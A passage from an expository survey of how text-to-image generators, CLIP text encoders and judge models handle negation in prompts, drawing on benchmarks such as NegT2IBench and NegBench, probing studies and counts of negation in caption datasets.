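| Separate words ("no streetlights") | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Objects | 0.051 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| Attributes | 0.043 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
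| Relations ("not on the table") | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Compositions | 0.039 | 0.041 | 0.025 |
| Nested statements | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.017 |

Antonyms were probably easiest because most name what to show instead, whereas "no streetlights" names only the thing to leave out. Affixes were in between, although for FLUX.2 they were hardly easier than separate words like "no".

The result for relations is harder to interpret. A cup that is not on the table still has to be somewhere, so the generator has to rearrange the scene, which is presumably more difficult than leaving something out. But the scoring models may also be worse at recognizing relations. A detector checking for "a cup on the table" may give the same score to any image with a cup and a table, wherever the cup is, and the index would then be near zero even for a correct pair.

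This weakness stays constant when two generators are compared on the same prompts, but not when relations are compared with objects. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking may partly reflect what the scoring models can detect. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image also scored lowest on relations, but those results are based on 240 pairs for GPT-Image-1.5 and fewer for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image.

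## Comparing negated with positive statements of equal length

A generator can fail on "the cup is not on the table" because it mishandles "not" or because it is bad at placing cups in general. NegT2IBench, which Elfatairy and colleagues published in October 2026, helps to separate these causes by comparing negated statements with positive statements of the same length. Eleven configurations of open-weight generators each produced four images for each of its 4,800 prompts, or 211,200 images in all.

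### Eight mixes of statements

A statement in NegT2IBench either gives an object a colour or material, or relates two objects by direction, distance, size or depth. Each prompt contains one to four statements, a number Elfatairy and colleagues call the load. They write the number of positive statements first and the number of negated statements second, so 1:0 is one positive statement and 0:1 is one negated statement. The eight mixes are 1:0, 0:1, 2:0, 1:1, 0:2, 2:1, 1:2 and 2:2, and each has 100 prompts in each of the six categories.

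The prompts follow fixed templates. "A photo of a red cup" becomes "a photo of a non-red cup", and "the backpack is above the parking meter" becomes "the backpack is not above the parking meter". Within a category, prompts with the same load always name the same number of objects. This is better than comparing "a red cup" with "a red cup with no spoon", where the second prompt is harder partly because it mentions more things. The longest prompts are still difficult, such as one describing a laptop, a zebra, a backpack, a surfboard and a carrot, with the laptop to the right of the zebra and the backpack but not below the surfboard or to the right of the carrot.

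The objects come from 79 classes in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs used to train and test object detectors. Elfatairy and colleagues left out people, so the test has no equivalent of the boy without shoes. It also doesn't test whether models can leave out an object, since it negates only colours, materials and relations.

Elfatairy and colleagues used a language model to pick out plausible combinations, but they gave priority to using every object and value about equally often. Some of the resulting prompts are therefore odd, such as "a non-plastic sandwich". Another prompt is "a non-brown orange", which an ordinary orange satisfies even if "non-brown" had no influence on the picture. The selection therefore reduces accidental success but doesn't eliminate it.

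### How detection and geometry score a picture

The scoring software first checks that a detector, RF-DETR-XL, finds every object the prompt names, and even a very low-confidence detection counts. A generator therefore can't satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by leaving out the bench. The picture also fails if it clearly contains more copies of an object than the prompt asked for.

If the objects are right, the software checks each statement separately. Other models outline the objects, compare their colours and materials with a list of words, and estimate their distance from the camera. The software then applies fixed rules to determine whether the statement is true.

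| Category | What the software measures | When the positive statement holds |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | How well the object matches each of ten colour words | The named colour is the best match or nearly tied with it |
| Material | How well the object matches each of four materials | The named material is the best match |
| Direction | The offset between the centres of the two objects | The offset is clearly in the named direction |
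| Distance | The gap between the objects, relative to their size | "Near" if the gap is under three quarters of their average radius, otherwise "far" |
| Size | The area or height of each object in the picture | One object exceeds the other by more than 5% |
| Depth | The estimated difference in distance from the camera | The difference is large enough, and objects further apart need a larger one |

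To judge distance, the software treats each object as a circle with the same area as that object. If the two circles have radii of 100 and 60 pixels, the average radius is 80, and the objects count as near each other if the gap between them is less than 60 pixels. The size rule uses apparent size, so a cup in the foreground can be "bigger than" a distant bus.

If a picture contains the right objects, it passes the negated prompt "the cup is non-red" exactly when it fails the positive prompt "the cup is red". A cup that looks equally red and pink counts as red, so it fails the negated prompt.

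For direction, size and depth, the software can also find that neither relation holds. If a horse and a dog are the same distance from the camera, neither is in front of the other, so the picture fails "the horse is in front of the dog" and passes "the horse is not in front of the dog". The pass is logically correct, but it is weaker evidence that the generator followed the negation than a picture with the horse behind the dog would be.

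### Agreement with people

Elfatairy and colleagues had 36 people check 600 of the pictures, with three people answering yes-or-no questions about each. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, here multiplied by 100. On whole pictures, the software scored 72.0 against the majority verdict, while a single annotator scored 65.6 against the other two. The annotator's comparison is slightly harder because two people make a less reliable standard than three. The software passed 46 pictures that people rejected and failed 31 that people accepted.

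These figures may be slightly too high, since Elfatairy and colleagues tuned the software's cutoffs on 140 of the same 600 pictures. The software's agreement with people was also lower on negated statements alone, at 56.4, but people's agreement with each other on these was only 59.7. All three people gave the same answer to 88% of the questions about positive statements but only 70% of those about negated ones. None of the questions contained a negation, so their wording can't explain the difference. Pictures that show something the prompt ruled out may more often be borderline, such as a bench that is partly wooden.

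The agreement is still much better than in T2I-NSI, where Gautam and colleagues found a kappa equivalent to 9 on this scale, although their software had to choose among several labels rather than just pass or fail a picture.

### Judge models and the wording of the question

Elfatairy and colleagues also tested eight judge models on the same 600 pictures. They first asked about every object and statement in positive form ("is the bench wooden?"), then repeated the questions with the negated statements phrased as negations ("is the bench non-wooden?"). All eight models agreed less with people when the questions contained negation, by 1.3 to 18.8 points.

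| Judge model | Agreement, positive questions | Agreement, negated questions | Answers that changed between the two forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 66.5 | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.7 | 54.1 | 62.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 69.5 | 52.6 | 51.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 69.0 | 50.2 | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.8 | 44.3 | 40.7% |
| VQAScore | 49.9 | 48.6 | 80.0% |

The last column should be 100%, because a bench cannot be both wooden and non-wooden. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer to both questions more than half the time. VQAScore lost only 1.3 points, but it was already one of the weakest judges.

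Rewording the questions given to a judge model can shift a generator's score considerably. People accepted 34.3% of the 600 pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 32.8% with positive questions and 44.5% with negated ones, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's acceptance rate fell from 24.5% to 14.7%. Someone scoring generators with negated questions could therefore mistake a ten-point error by the judge for a difference in how well the generators handle negation.

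*NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn 7,379 questions about pictures into negated ones with two possible answers each, such as "Who did not write this book?" Twenty vision-language models scored an average of 29.7 percentage points lower on the negated questions than on the originals. The best model's accuracy fell from 92.2% to 72.7%, while people answered 89% of a sample of the negated questions correctly.

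Asking a judge about the whole prompt at once doesn't solve the problem. In the 600-picture test, the best agreement for any judge fell to 48.4 with this method. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason in *FINER*. They asked models about descriptions that were false in one detail and found that longer descriptions were harder to reject. On one set of photographs, the accuracy of InternVL3.5-14B fell from about 80% to about 20% as the descriptions grew more detailed. A judge might similarly accept a picture that satisfies only three of a prompt's four statements.

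Detectors can also become outdated. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a fixed scoring program drifts away from human judgment as generators improve. Its main example is GenEval, an older test that also uses a detector. *EPIC* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 pictures that GenEval had failed, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them to be correct. GPT-5.5 can be wrong too, and nobody rechecked the pictures that GenEval had passed. NegT2IBench borrows parts of GenEval's design but uses newer detectors. Its scores matched people's fairly well in 2026, but future users will need to repeat that comparison.

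### One negated statement against one positive statement

Nine of the eleven configurations scored lower on one negated statement than on one positive statement, by an average of 22.7 points. One of the nine, Janus-Pro-7B, lost only 0.4 points, well within chance variation of about two points. The two that did not score lower are both versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model that also has the lowest overall scores. One of them uses NegationCLIP, a text encoder trained to handle negation better.

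The loss varies widely between categories. Colour fell from 85.0% to 31.3%. Material fell by 17.0 points, size by 16.6 and direction by 14.6. Distance barely changed, from 45.8% to 43.2%, and depth rose slightly, from 41.7% to 44.0%.

The rise for depth comes mostly from ambiguous pictures. Across all prompts, 55.5% of the negated depth statements that passed did so only because the software found neither object clearly in front. The corresponding share was 9.2% for direction, 2.9% for size and almost zero for distance.

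Elfatairy and colleagues also found that the categories with the highest positive scores fell the most under negation. A generator that draws the requested colour 85% of the time can drop much further than one that seldom gets the depth right, so a large drop for colour doesn't necessarily mean that colour is the hardest thing to negate.

### What a generator would score if it ignored "non-"

If a generator treated "a non-red cup" exactly like "a red cup", it would produce the same kind of picture for both prompts, and any picture that passed as red would fail as non-red. Since 85.0% of pictures passed the positive colour prompts, at most 15.0% could pass the negated ones. The true limit would be a little lower, because some of the remaining 15% have a missing or duplicated cup and would fail both prompts.

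The actual score was 31.3%, more than twice this limit, so the "non-" seems to have had some effect, though this conclusion depends on a few assumptions.

The most important condition for the comparison is that the positive and negated prompts are equally suited to it. Elfatairy and colleagues say that prompts with the same load differ only in polarity, and the examples they show fit that description. If the negated prompts included more cases like the non-brown orange, a generator that ignored "non-" could score above 15%.

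The 16-point gap is too large to be explained by random variation between pictures, since each of the two figures is based on 4,400 pictures. But a few generators could still respond to "non-" while several don't, which would not be visible in the averages.

The argument holds even if the software sometimes misidentifies colours. If it mistook some red cups for orange ones, it would make the same mistake for both prompts, and the two scores would still add up to no more than 100%.

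The effect of negation that Elfatairy and colleagues found could come from generators that sometimes drop an unusual expression and never exclude a colour. If 95% of ordinary cups aren't red, and 15% of cups requested as red come out another colour, a generator that dropped the whole phrase "non-red" in a fifth of its pictures, and only the "non-" in the rest, would score 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 15 = 31%. This is almost exactly the score they found. A generator that gave each cup one of the ten colours at random would score much higher on the negated prompts, at about 90%.

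The same reasoning makes the distance scores look less impressive. Every pair of objects is either near or far, and the benchmark uses the two words about equally often. A generator that ignored the statement and always drew the objects close together would satisfy about half the positive statements and half the negated ones. Missing and extra objects would bring both scores somewhat below 50%. The observed 45.8% and 43.2% are about what we'd expect if "near", "far" and "not" had no influence on the generators.

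This may also explain why relations had the lowest scores in T2I-NSI but comparatively small losses in NegT2IBench. If a generator draws nearly the same arrangement regardless of the prompt, the two pictures in a T2I-NSI pair will hardly differ, and the positive score in NegT2IBench will be too low to fall much.

### Why the size of the drop does not rank the models

FLUX.2-klein-9B and Janus-Pro-7B have the same overall score, 26.6%, but opposite strengths. FLUX.2-klein-9B falls from 72.8% on one positive statement to 29.0% on one negated statement, the largest drop of any model. Janus-Pro-7B barely changes, going from 55.2% to 54.8%, and has the highest negated score, though this may not mean it is nearly immune to the problem.

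However, the drop depends heavily on how well the generator handles positive statements. A generator that rarely draws what a positive prompt describes would also rarely draw what a negated prompt excludes, and might even do better on negated prompts than on positive ones. This probably happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The limit used above for colour is another way to compare the models. If "not" and "non-" had no effect, each generator's score on the negated prompts could be at most 100% minus its positive score.

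| Generator | One positive statement | One negated statement | Limit if the negation had no effect | Negated score minus limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3% | 42.6% | 23.7% | +18.9 |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2% | 48.7% | 32.8% | +15.9 |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 66.2% | 44.7% | 33.8% | +10.9 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2% | 54.8% | 44.8% | +10.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.9% | 47.5% | 42.1% | +5.4 |
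| Qwen-Image | 67.5% | 35.2% | 32.5% | +2.7 |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8% | 29.0% | 27.2% | +1.8 |
| HiDream-I1 | 54.8% | 43.9% | 45.2% | −1.3 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 63.7% | 31.4% | 36.3% | −4.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1% | 44.1% | 63.9% | −19.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP | 35.7% | 44.3% | 64.3% | −20.0 |

The order of the models changes completely. FLUX.2-dev has the second-largest drop, 33.7 points, but it exceeds its limit by the widest margin of any model. FLUX.2-klein-9B is so close to its limit that, on average, its pictures are hard to tell apart from those of a generator that ignored the negation.

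This isn't a proper ranking either. The limit counts pictures with missing or extra objects as possible successes, although they fail both kinds of prompt. A negative number in the last column therefore doesn't show that a generator ignores negation, and generators that often omit objects look worse than they should. A generator could also score higher by ignoring the whole phrase. Elfatairy and colleagues consider only comparisons within a single model safe, and the table mostly supports them.

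The models' settings also differed, which is another reason not to rank them closely. Elfatairy and colleagues ran each generator as its developers intended, so the number of steps and the image size varied. They used the prompts as written, left the negative prompt field empty, and didn't test any commercial products.

### More statements in one prompt

Accuracy fell quickly as prompts grew longer. The best score on any mix was 76.3% with one statement, 50.1% with two, 17.9% with three and 8.4% with four.

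The nine configurations that did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one also did best on two statements when both were positive. FLUX.2-dev, for example, scored 50.1% on two positive statements, 22.8% on one positive and one negated, and 23.8% on two negated. Replacing the remaining positive statement with a second negated one had no consistent effect across the generators.

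HunyuanImage-2.1 scored 8.4% at the highest load, where an image must satisfy two positive and two negated statements at once. If each statement succeeded independently at the model's single-statement rate, all four would succeed about 0.662² × 0.447² = 8.8% of the time. The same calculation gives 10.6% for FLUX.2-dev, which scored 6.4%. These estimates are rough because they use averages over categories and ignore the extra objects in longer prompts. They suggest that much of the drop comes from requiring all four statements to be right at once, and that combining negations may itself add only a little difficulty.

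### What the failed pictures show

Each failed statement has one recorded cause. Elfatairy and colleagues counted 280,067 failed statements out of 475,200.

| Cause of failure | Share of failed statements |
|---|---|
| The picture shows what the prompt forbade | 41.5% |
| The picture doesn't show what the prompt asked for | 25.9% |
| Too many copies of an object | 15.0% |
| An object is missing | 12.6% |
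| A positive relation was too ambiguous to confirm | 5.0% |

The 41.5% is a share of failures. Since half of the statements in the test were negated, it corresponds to about 49% of the negated statements. Colour has the largest share of such failures, at 61%.

Negated statements also failed more often than positive ones within the same prompts. In prompts with one of each, the negated statement accounted for 43% of the failures and the positive one for 26%. The rest were problems with the objects or ambiguous relations. Because both statements describe the same image, neither prompt length nor overall image quality can explain the difference.

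### The missing control prompt

NegT2IBench still lacks a third kind of prompt, such as "a photo of a cup", that would show how often the forbidden feature is absent when the prompt doesn't mention it. Elfatairy and colleagues also test only two constructions, "non-" before a colour or material and "is not" before a relation, and only in English. Few people would write "a non-red cup", and a generator might respond differently to "a cup that isn't red".

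Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*, ran a similar control for objects. They collected 200 prompts for which generators often add an unrequested object, such as a bathtub for "A bathroom". They then compared each original prompt with a version ending in "without" and the object's name. A judge model, which agreed with human judgments 91% of the time, checked whether the object was absent.

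| Generator | Absent when the prompt doesn't mention it | Absent when the prompt says "without" it |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX-dev | 14.4% | 3.9% |
| FLUX-schnell | 24.5% | 4.1% |

Adding "without a bathtub" made a bathtub more likely to appear. Ko and colleagues chose objects that generators tend to add, so the low figures in the middle column aren't typical of all objects. The columns can still be compared, because only the added phrase changed. The object's name evidently influenced the image more than the "without" in front of it, so for these prompts the generators would have done better if they had ignored the whole phrase.

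## Text encoders and the captions they learn from

When Ko and colleagues added "without a bathtub" to a prompt, the pictures contained more bathtubs. The text encoder is the first place where the word "without" could lose its effect. Researchers have studied CLIP's text encoder most closely because many generators use it and it can be tested without generating images.

### How CLIP learns to match captions with pictures

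CLIP has two encoders, one for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a single vector. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million pictures with accompanying text, according to *oboro* (2025). The similarity of a picture and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their vectors **u** and **v**:

similarity = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

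Training uses about 32,000 picture-caption pairs at a time (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023, *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*). The program calculates the similarity of every picture in this batch to every caption, about a billion numbers in all. It then adjusts both encoders so that each picture becomes more similar to its own caption than to the other captions, and each caption more similar to its own picture than to the other pictures.

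Suppose one caption in the batch is "a dog with no collar". To match it with its photograph, CLIP has to tell it apart from thousands of captions about beaches, sofas and birthday cakes, which it can do mostly from the word "dog". The "no" would matter only if the batch also contained a similar dog wearing a collar. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, point out that such pairs rarely appear in the same batch. A model can therefore do well in training by treating a caption as a "bag of words", largely ignoring how the words are arranged.

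### Why "a dog" and "no dog" can land close together

The following invented example uses vectors of three numbers, while CLIP uses hundreds. The first number stands for dogs, the second for grass and the third for emptiness. All the vectors have length 1, so the similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers.

- Photograph of a dog on a lawn: (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- Photograph of an empty lawn: (0, 0.8, 0.6)
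- "a dog": (1, 0, 0)
- "no dog": (0.96, 0, 0.28)

The two captions have a similarity of 0.96 to each other. Their similarities to the photographs are as follows.

| | "a dog" | "no dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Empty lawn | 0.00 | 0.17 |

Adding "no" lowers the dog photograph's score slightly and raises the empty lawn's, as it should, but a search for "no dog" still returns the dog photograph.

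CLIP does much the same with real photographs. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how it ranks pictures for "a X" and "no X", where X is an everyday object, and found a correlation of 0.94 between the two rankings. For "a X", a picture with the object scored higher than one without it 88% of the time. For "no X", the picture without the object scored higher only 11.2% of the time, close to the 12% that would be expected if the "no" had no effect.

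CLIP recognizes the object but mishandles the negation. Alshehri and colleagues also took CLIP's score for the object alone and reversed it outside the model, so that a high score for "dog" became a low score for "no dog". With the reversed scores, the right picture scored highest 88.7% of the time.

### NegBench

The most widely used test of this weakness is NegBench, which Alhamoud and colleagues introduced in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*. It has about 79,000 examples in 18 variations, covering photographs, videos and medical images. A language model reworded most of the captions so that they don't all follow one template.

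One of its two tasks is retrieval, in which the model has to find the picture that fits a caption such as "a beach with no people". CLIP put the right photograph among its first five results for 54.8% of ordinary COCO captions and 48.0% of negated ones. The drop was larger on a set of 10,000 pairs of generated images that differ in whether one object is present, where a version of CLIP trained to be more sensitive to word order lost 23 points.

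Retrieval scores are hard to interpret, however, because NegBench counts only one picture as correct for each caption, and a caption about a kitchen with no person in it fits many pictures. Sammani and colleagues used a judge model to check CLIP's results for the COCO captions. CLIP's first result was the labelled picture 24% of the time, but the judge model rated it as satisfying the caption about 40% of the time.

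The other task avoids this problem. The model is given a picture and chooses among four descriptions, which may affirm something, deny something or do both. Random guessing would score 25%. CLIP scored 39% on COCO, the best result among the five CLIP models that Alhamoud and colleagues compared. Versions with up to seven times as many parameters did no better.

The breakdown by question type shows that a score of 39% reflects something other than weak understanding plus a lot of guessing. Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026) measured CLIP again in *Negation Through Affirmation* and got these results.

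| Kind of correct answer | COCO | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Only affirms ("includes a fridge") | 69.1% | 82.6% |
| Affirms and denies ("includes a fridge but not a dog") | 39.3% | 59.0% |
| Only denies ("does not include a dog") | 6.8% | 3.3% |

The scores in the last row are far below chance, so CLIP must be choosing wrong answers systematically. Suppose a picture shows a kitchen with a fridge and no dog. The correct description mentions a dog, which isn't in the picture, while the wrong description, "does not include a fridge", mentions something that is. If "not" has little influence on CLIP's scores, the wrong description scores higher. Alhamoud and colleagues found that this was the most common kind of mistake and call the tendency affirmation bias.

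They found a different error in ConCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had trained on negated captions built from templates. ConCLIP separates negated captions from affirmative ones, but it gives nearly all negated captions the same embedding, regardless of what they negate. For example, "no dog" and "no fridge" have almost identical embeddings.

### Where "no" goes inside the encoder

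CLIP's text encoder has twelve layers, each of which produces a vector for every token in the caption. Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, traced negation through these layers. They ran a sentence like "There are no giraffes" through the encoder and saved all the vectors. Then they ran "There are some giraffes", but replaced one vector with the saved vector from the same layer and position. If this made the encoder's output behave as it does for the negated sentence, the saved vector must carry the negation.

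Up to layer 3, only the position of the word "no" had much effect. At layer 4 that effect dropped sharply, and information about the negation moved to the last two positions in the sentence. In the middle layers, no single position held most of it. In the final layers it was at the last position, which CLIP uses as its summary of the whole caption. Quantmeyer and colleagues also found that only about 8% of the attention heads, the components that move information between positions, attended noticeably more to "no" than to "some". The strongest of these was in layer 4.

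So CLIP has some mechanism for passing "no" along, but this doesn't explain its mistakes, because the heads paid as much attention to "no" when CLIP chose the wrong caption as when it chose the right one. CLIP was right on only 68.6% of the 490 examples, and the path described above comes from the 153 that it got clearly right. Quantmeyer and colleagues concede that their method can't show why the others failed. They found that CLIP was right more often when the object took up more of the picture, a factor unrelated to language.

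Sammani and colleagues had a language model write a negated version of each of 4,000 COCO captions, then trained a simple classifier to tell the originals from the negated versions using only the vector at the last position. By layer 4, the classifier was right at least 99% of the time. This is consistent with Quantmeyer and colleagues' finding that the negation reaches the end of the sentence at layer 4.

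The classifier only has to detect that the caption contains a negation somewhere, so its 99% is limited evidence that the vector records what the negation applies to. ConCLIP would presumably pass such a test too.

In a harder test, Kamath, Hessel and Chang trained a large language model to rebuild the whole caption from CLIP's final vector, and they counted only exact matches.

| Caption | CLIP, smaller version | CLIP, larger version | CLIP with a text encoder first trained on text alone |
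|---|---|---|---|
| "an orange cat" | 38.2% | 81.8% | 17.0% |
| "a cat that is not orange" | 18.0% | 10.4% | 43.8% |
| "a cat yawning" | 15.4% | 71.6% | 30.0% |
| "a cat that is not yawning" | 6.8% | 7.8% | 58.4% |

The larger CLIP preserved far more of the affirmative captions than the smaller one, but hardly any more of the negated ones. The model in the right-hand column, whose text encoder was trained on ordinary text before any images, handled negation much better. However, exact matching counts a rebuilt caption as a failure if any word is wrong, even when the "not" is in place.

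### Present but too weak

Even if the last position encodes the negation, "no dog" still retrieves pictures of dogs. To find out why, Alshehri and colleagues split the vector for "no dog" into a part that points the same way as the vector for "a dog" and a remainder. Pictures without the object ranked above pictures with it only 12% of the time when the full vector was used, but 68% of the time when the remainder was used alone. The remainder therefore points roughly the right way but is too small to change the ranking.

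In the invented example, the remainder is the 0.28. Multiplying it by five raises the empty lawn's score from 0.17 to 0.84 while the dog photograph stays at 0.77, so the search now returns the empty lawn. (Rescaling the vector to length 1 afterwards would shrink both scores by the same factor.) When Alshehri and colleagues amplified the remainder in the real CLIP, the right picture scored highest up to about 66% of the time. This didn't work for "neither A nor B", because the remainder pointed in the wrong direction.

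Sammani and colleagues used their classifier for a similar purpose. Its weights define a direction in CLIP's vector space that points from affirmative captions towards negated ones. While the encoder processed a negated query, they replaced 13% of the vector at each layer with this direction. On 900 short queries, such as a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier, this steering raised the share of first results accepted by a judge model from 44.9% to 54.3%. A CLIP model retrained on negated captions for 12 million pictures reached 53.1%, but it slightly outperformed steering when smaller judge models did the scoring.

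They also tried ten unusual queries, such as "a book not made of paper". CLIP's first result was right for six, and the steered version's for eight. A difference of two queries could easily be chance.

These experiments help resolve an apparent contradiction. Alhamoud and colleagues plotted CLIP's final vectors for many captions and found that the affirmative and negated ones overlapped. *Not Just What's There* (2026) includes a similar plot, in which "there is a woman" is right next to "there is not a woman". Such plots show the largest differences between vectors, so a small difference that is nearly the same for every caption can be invisible in them and still easy for a classifier to find.

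None of this work tested image generation, so applying it to generators takes some care. Most of the tests above use a single vector for the whole caption, but Stable Diffusion uses one per token. In principle, the image model could get the negation from the vector for "no" or for a later token, but not from an earlier one, because each vector depends only on its own token and those before it. The vector for "shoes" can therefore carry the negation in "a boy with no shoes" but not in "a boy whose shoes are not there".

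### Generators that read prompts with a language model

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL rely on CLIP. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine it with T5, a Google language model trained only on text, and some newer systems use a general-purpose language model. Since pre-training on text helped CLIP retain negation, generators that use a language model should handle "no" better.

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), which introduced Google's Imagen, gave early evidence for using language models as text encoders. People preferred pictures made with the language model T5 to those made with CLIP in all eleven categories of the DrawBench test prompts. But DrawBench doesn't test negation, according to *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey by Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026).

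Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) ran a much more direct test in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*. They trained 27 image models with the same design, training pictures and settings, but varied the text encoder and how they read its output. Each model generated pictures from 1,600 prompts, some with negation, and GPT-4o scored each picture from 0 to 1 on how well it matched its prompt.

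| Text encoder | Layers used | Negation | Average of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Last | 0.480 | 0.622 |
| Mistral-7B | Last | 0.524 | 0.675 |
| Qwen2-7B | Last | 0.552 | 0.683 |
| T5-XXL | Last | 0.599 | 0.741 |
| Mistral-7B | Average of all | 0.630 | 0.769 |
| bge-Gemma2 | Average of all | 0.712 | 0.789 |

Every other encoder in the table beat CLIP on negation. T5 raised both the negation score and the average score by 0.119 over CLIP, so it helped with difficult prompts in general rather than negation in particular. The best encoder, bge-Gemma2, is a language model that its developers retrained to represent the meaning of whole texts. It scored 0.113 higher than T5 on negation and only 0.048 higher on average, but negation was still its weakest category.

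The choice of which encoder layers the image model used also made a large difference. Mistral-7B did worse than T5 on negation when the image model used only Mistral-7B's last layer, and better when it used an average of all the layers. Qwen-Image also uses only its encoder's last layer, but its design and training differ from those of Wang and colleagues' models in many other ways, so this choice may not hurt its performance.

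There are two reasons to be cautious about the scores. First, a language model had expanded the prompts, and the added details may help the image model more than the "not" does. For example, one expanded prompt about a dog "not in a tiny sweater" goes on to describe a fluffy white dog in a field. Long prompts also put CLIP at a disadvantage because it reads at most 77 tokens. Second, GPT-4o had to judge prompts containing negations, and Elfatairy and colleagues showed how much negations can distort the answers of other judge models.

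Tests of larger systems, published in 2026, suggest that a language-model encoder doesn't solve the problem. Qwen-Image scored close to zero on Gautam and colleagues' index, and in tests by Elfatairy and colleagues it barely exceeded what a generator that ignored "not" could achieve. One possible reason is that, even if the encoder represents "no shoes" perfectly, the image model still needs training on enough pictures with captions like that to learn what to draw.

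### How often captions mention an absence

*Know "No" Better* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) counts negation words in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. *Pragmatic factors in image description* (van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott, 2016) searches for negations in two collections of descriptions that paid workers wrote for researchers.

| Collection | Captions with a negation | Share of all captions |
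|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 2.91 million of 414 million | 0.70% |
| Flickr30K | 896 | 0.56% |
| COCO | 3,339 | 0.54% |

The shares are similar even though web captions and paid descriptions are very different kinds of text. The shares are based on different word lists, and the count for Flickr30K and COCO left out affixes such as "un-" and "-less".

Many of the web captions would be useless for learning what "no" looks like. Park and colleagues show one for a plate of ribs that says the reader will not fail with this technique, and another about changing a car battery without losing settings. In both, the negation is about the article, and the picture would be the same without the negation.

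The paid descriptions are about the pictures, and they show when people mention an absence. The workers were told to describe only what they could see. When they used a negation anyway, it was usually another case of plausible denial, because something they expected was missing, such as a cap on a woman at a graduation. Each picture had five descriptions, and in 86% of the Flickr30K pictures where anyone used a negation, only one of the five did. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) found that Dutch and German speakers also used negation rarely, and sometimes for the same pictures as English speakers. For example, people in all three languages described a man with two prosthetic legs as having no legs.

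People also negate a very limited range of things. About a third of the negations in Flickr30K (282) describe people without shirts, and another 59 describe people without shoes. By this count, "a boy who has no shoes" is one of the more common negations, yet generators still get it wrong. Some descriptions are built like contrastive prompts, such as one of three teenagers, "two without shoes", which implies that the third is wearing them.

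Captions can also describe an absence without a negation word, by calling a boy barefoot, a room empty or a tree bare. Many training images of bare feet are therefore paired with "barefoot" rather than "no shoes". This would explain why a generator can draw a barefoot boy on request but fail when the prompt says "no shoes".

### From rare words to wrong pictures

Vatsa, Bharati and Singh name the near-total absence of explicit negation in training data as a main cause of the failures, and many other researchers agree. The counts alone don't establish that rarity is a cause, because LAION-400M has 2.91 million captions with a negation, and CLIP presumably recognizes many objects that appear in far fewer. The counts also come from the wrong dataset for some generators, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which uses a CLIP model that OpenAI trained on different data.

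Retraining gives better evidence because it changes little besides the captions. Alhamoud and colleagues retrained CLIP on roughly 70 million captions that include negations, written by a language model for about 10 million pictures. Its score on the COCO multiple-choice questions rose from 39.2% to 54.4%. Retraining on the original captions of the same pictures lowered the score to 34.7%, so the gain came from the negated captions. NegationCLIP and *TNG-CLIP* (2025) also retrain CLIP on captions that include negations.

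But the retrained model still fails the simplest test. When Alshehri and colleagues gave it "no X", it chose the picture without the object only 12.7% of the time, hardly more often than the original CLIP. The best of the five retrained versions they tested reached 19.0%. They argue that more captions can't fix this because the model reduces the match between a picture and a caption to a single similarity score. Vatsa and colleagues report in *From No to Know* that training language models on more negated examples doesn't necessarily improve their understanding of negation either.

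In their survey, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh also suggest that models struggle with negation because a negated prompt fits more scenes than an affirmative one. This may make it harder for a generator to settle on a picture, but it should also make it easier to be right by chance, so it can't explain why the forbidden thing appears.

Probing shows what information the encoder's vectors contain, but the image model may not use it. A classifier that detects "no" in 99% of captions has had thousands of examples to learn that one distinction, while an image model learns whatever helps it draw millions of mostly affirmative captions. Similarly, Kamath, Hessel and Chang found that when they couldn't recover a property of a caption from its vector, CLIP also failed to match pictures by that property, but it didn't always succeed when they could.

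To find the cause of a wrong picture, researchers have to change one part of the generator and regenerate the picture. Wang and colleagues did this for the encoder. The equivalent test for captions would be to train the same image model twice with the same encoder and pictures, adding accurate statements of what the pictures lack to only one run's captions.

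## Changing one part of the system

Several research groups have tried to fix negation by changing one part of a generator and leaving the rest alone, which also tests whether that part was at fault. If a new text encoder makes the shoes disappear, the old encoder was part of the problem, and the image model could already draw the barefoot boy. The inference is weaker when a repair works around a fault instead of removing it, just as glasses correct blurred sight even though a lack of glasses didn't cause the blur.

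### Retraining the text encoder

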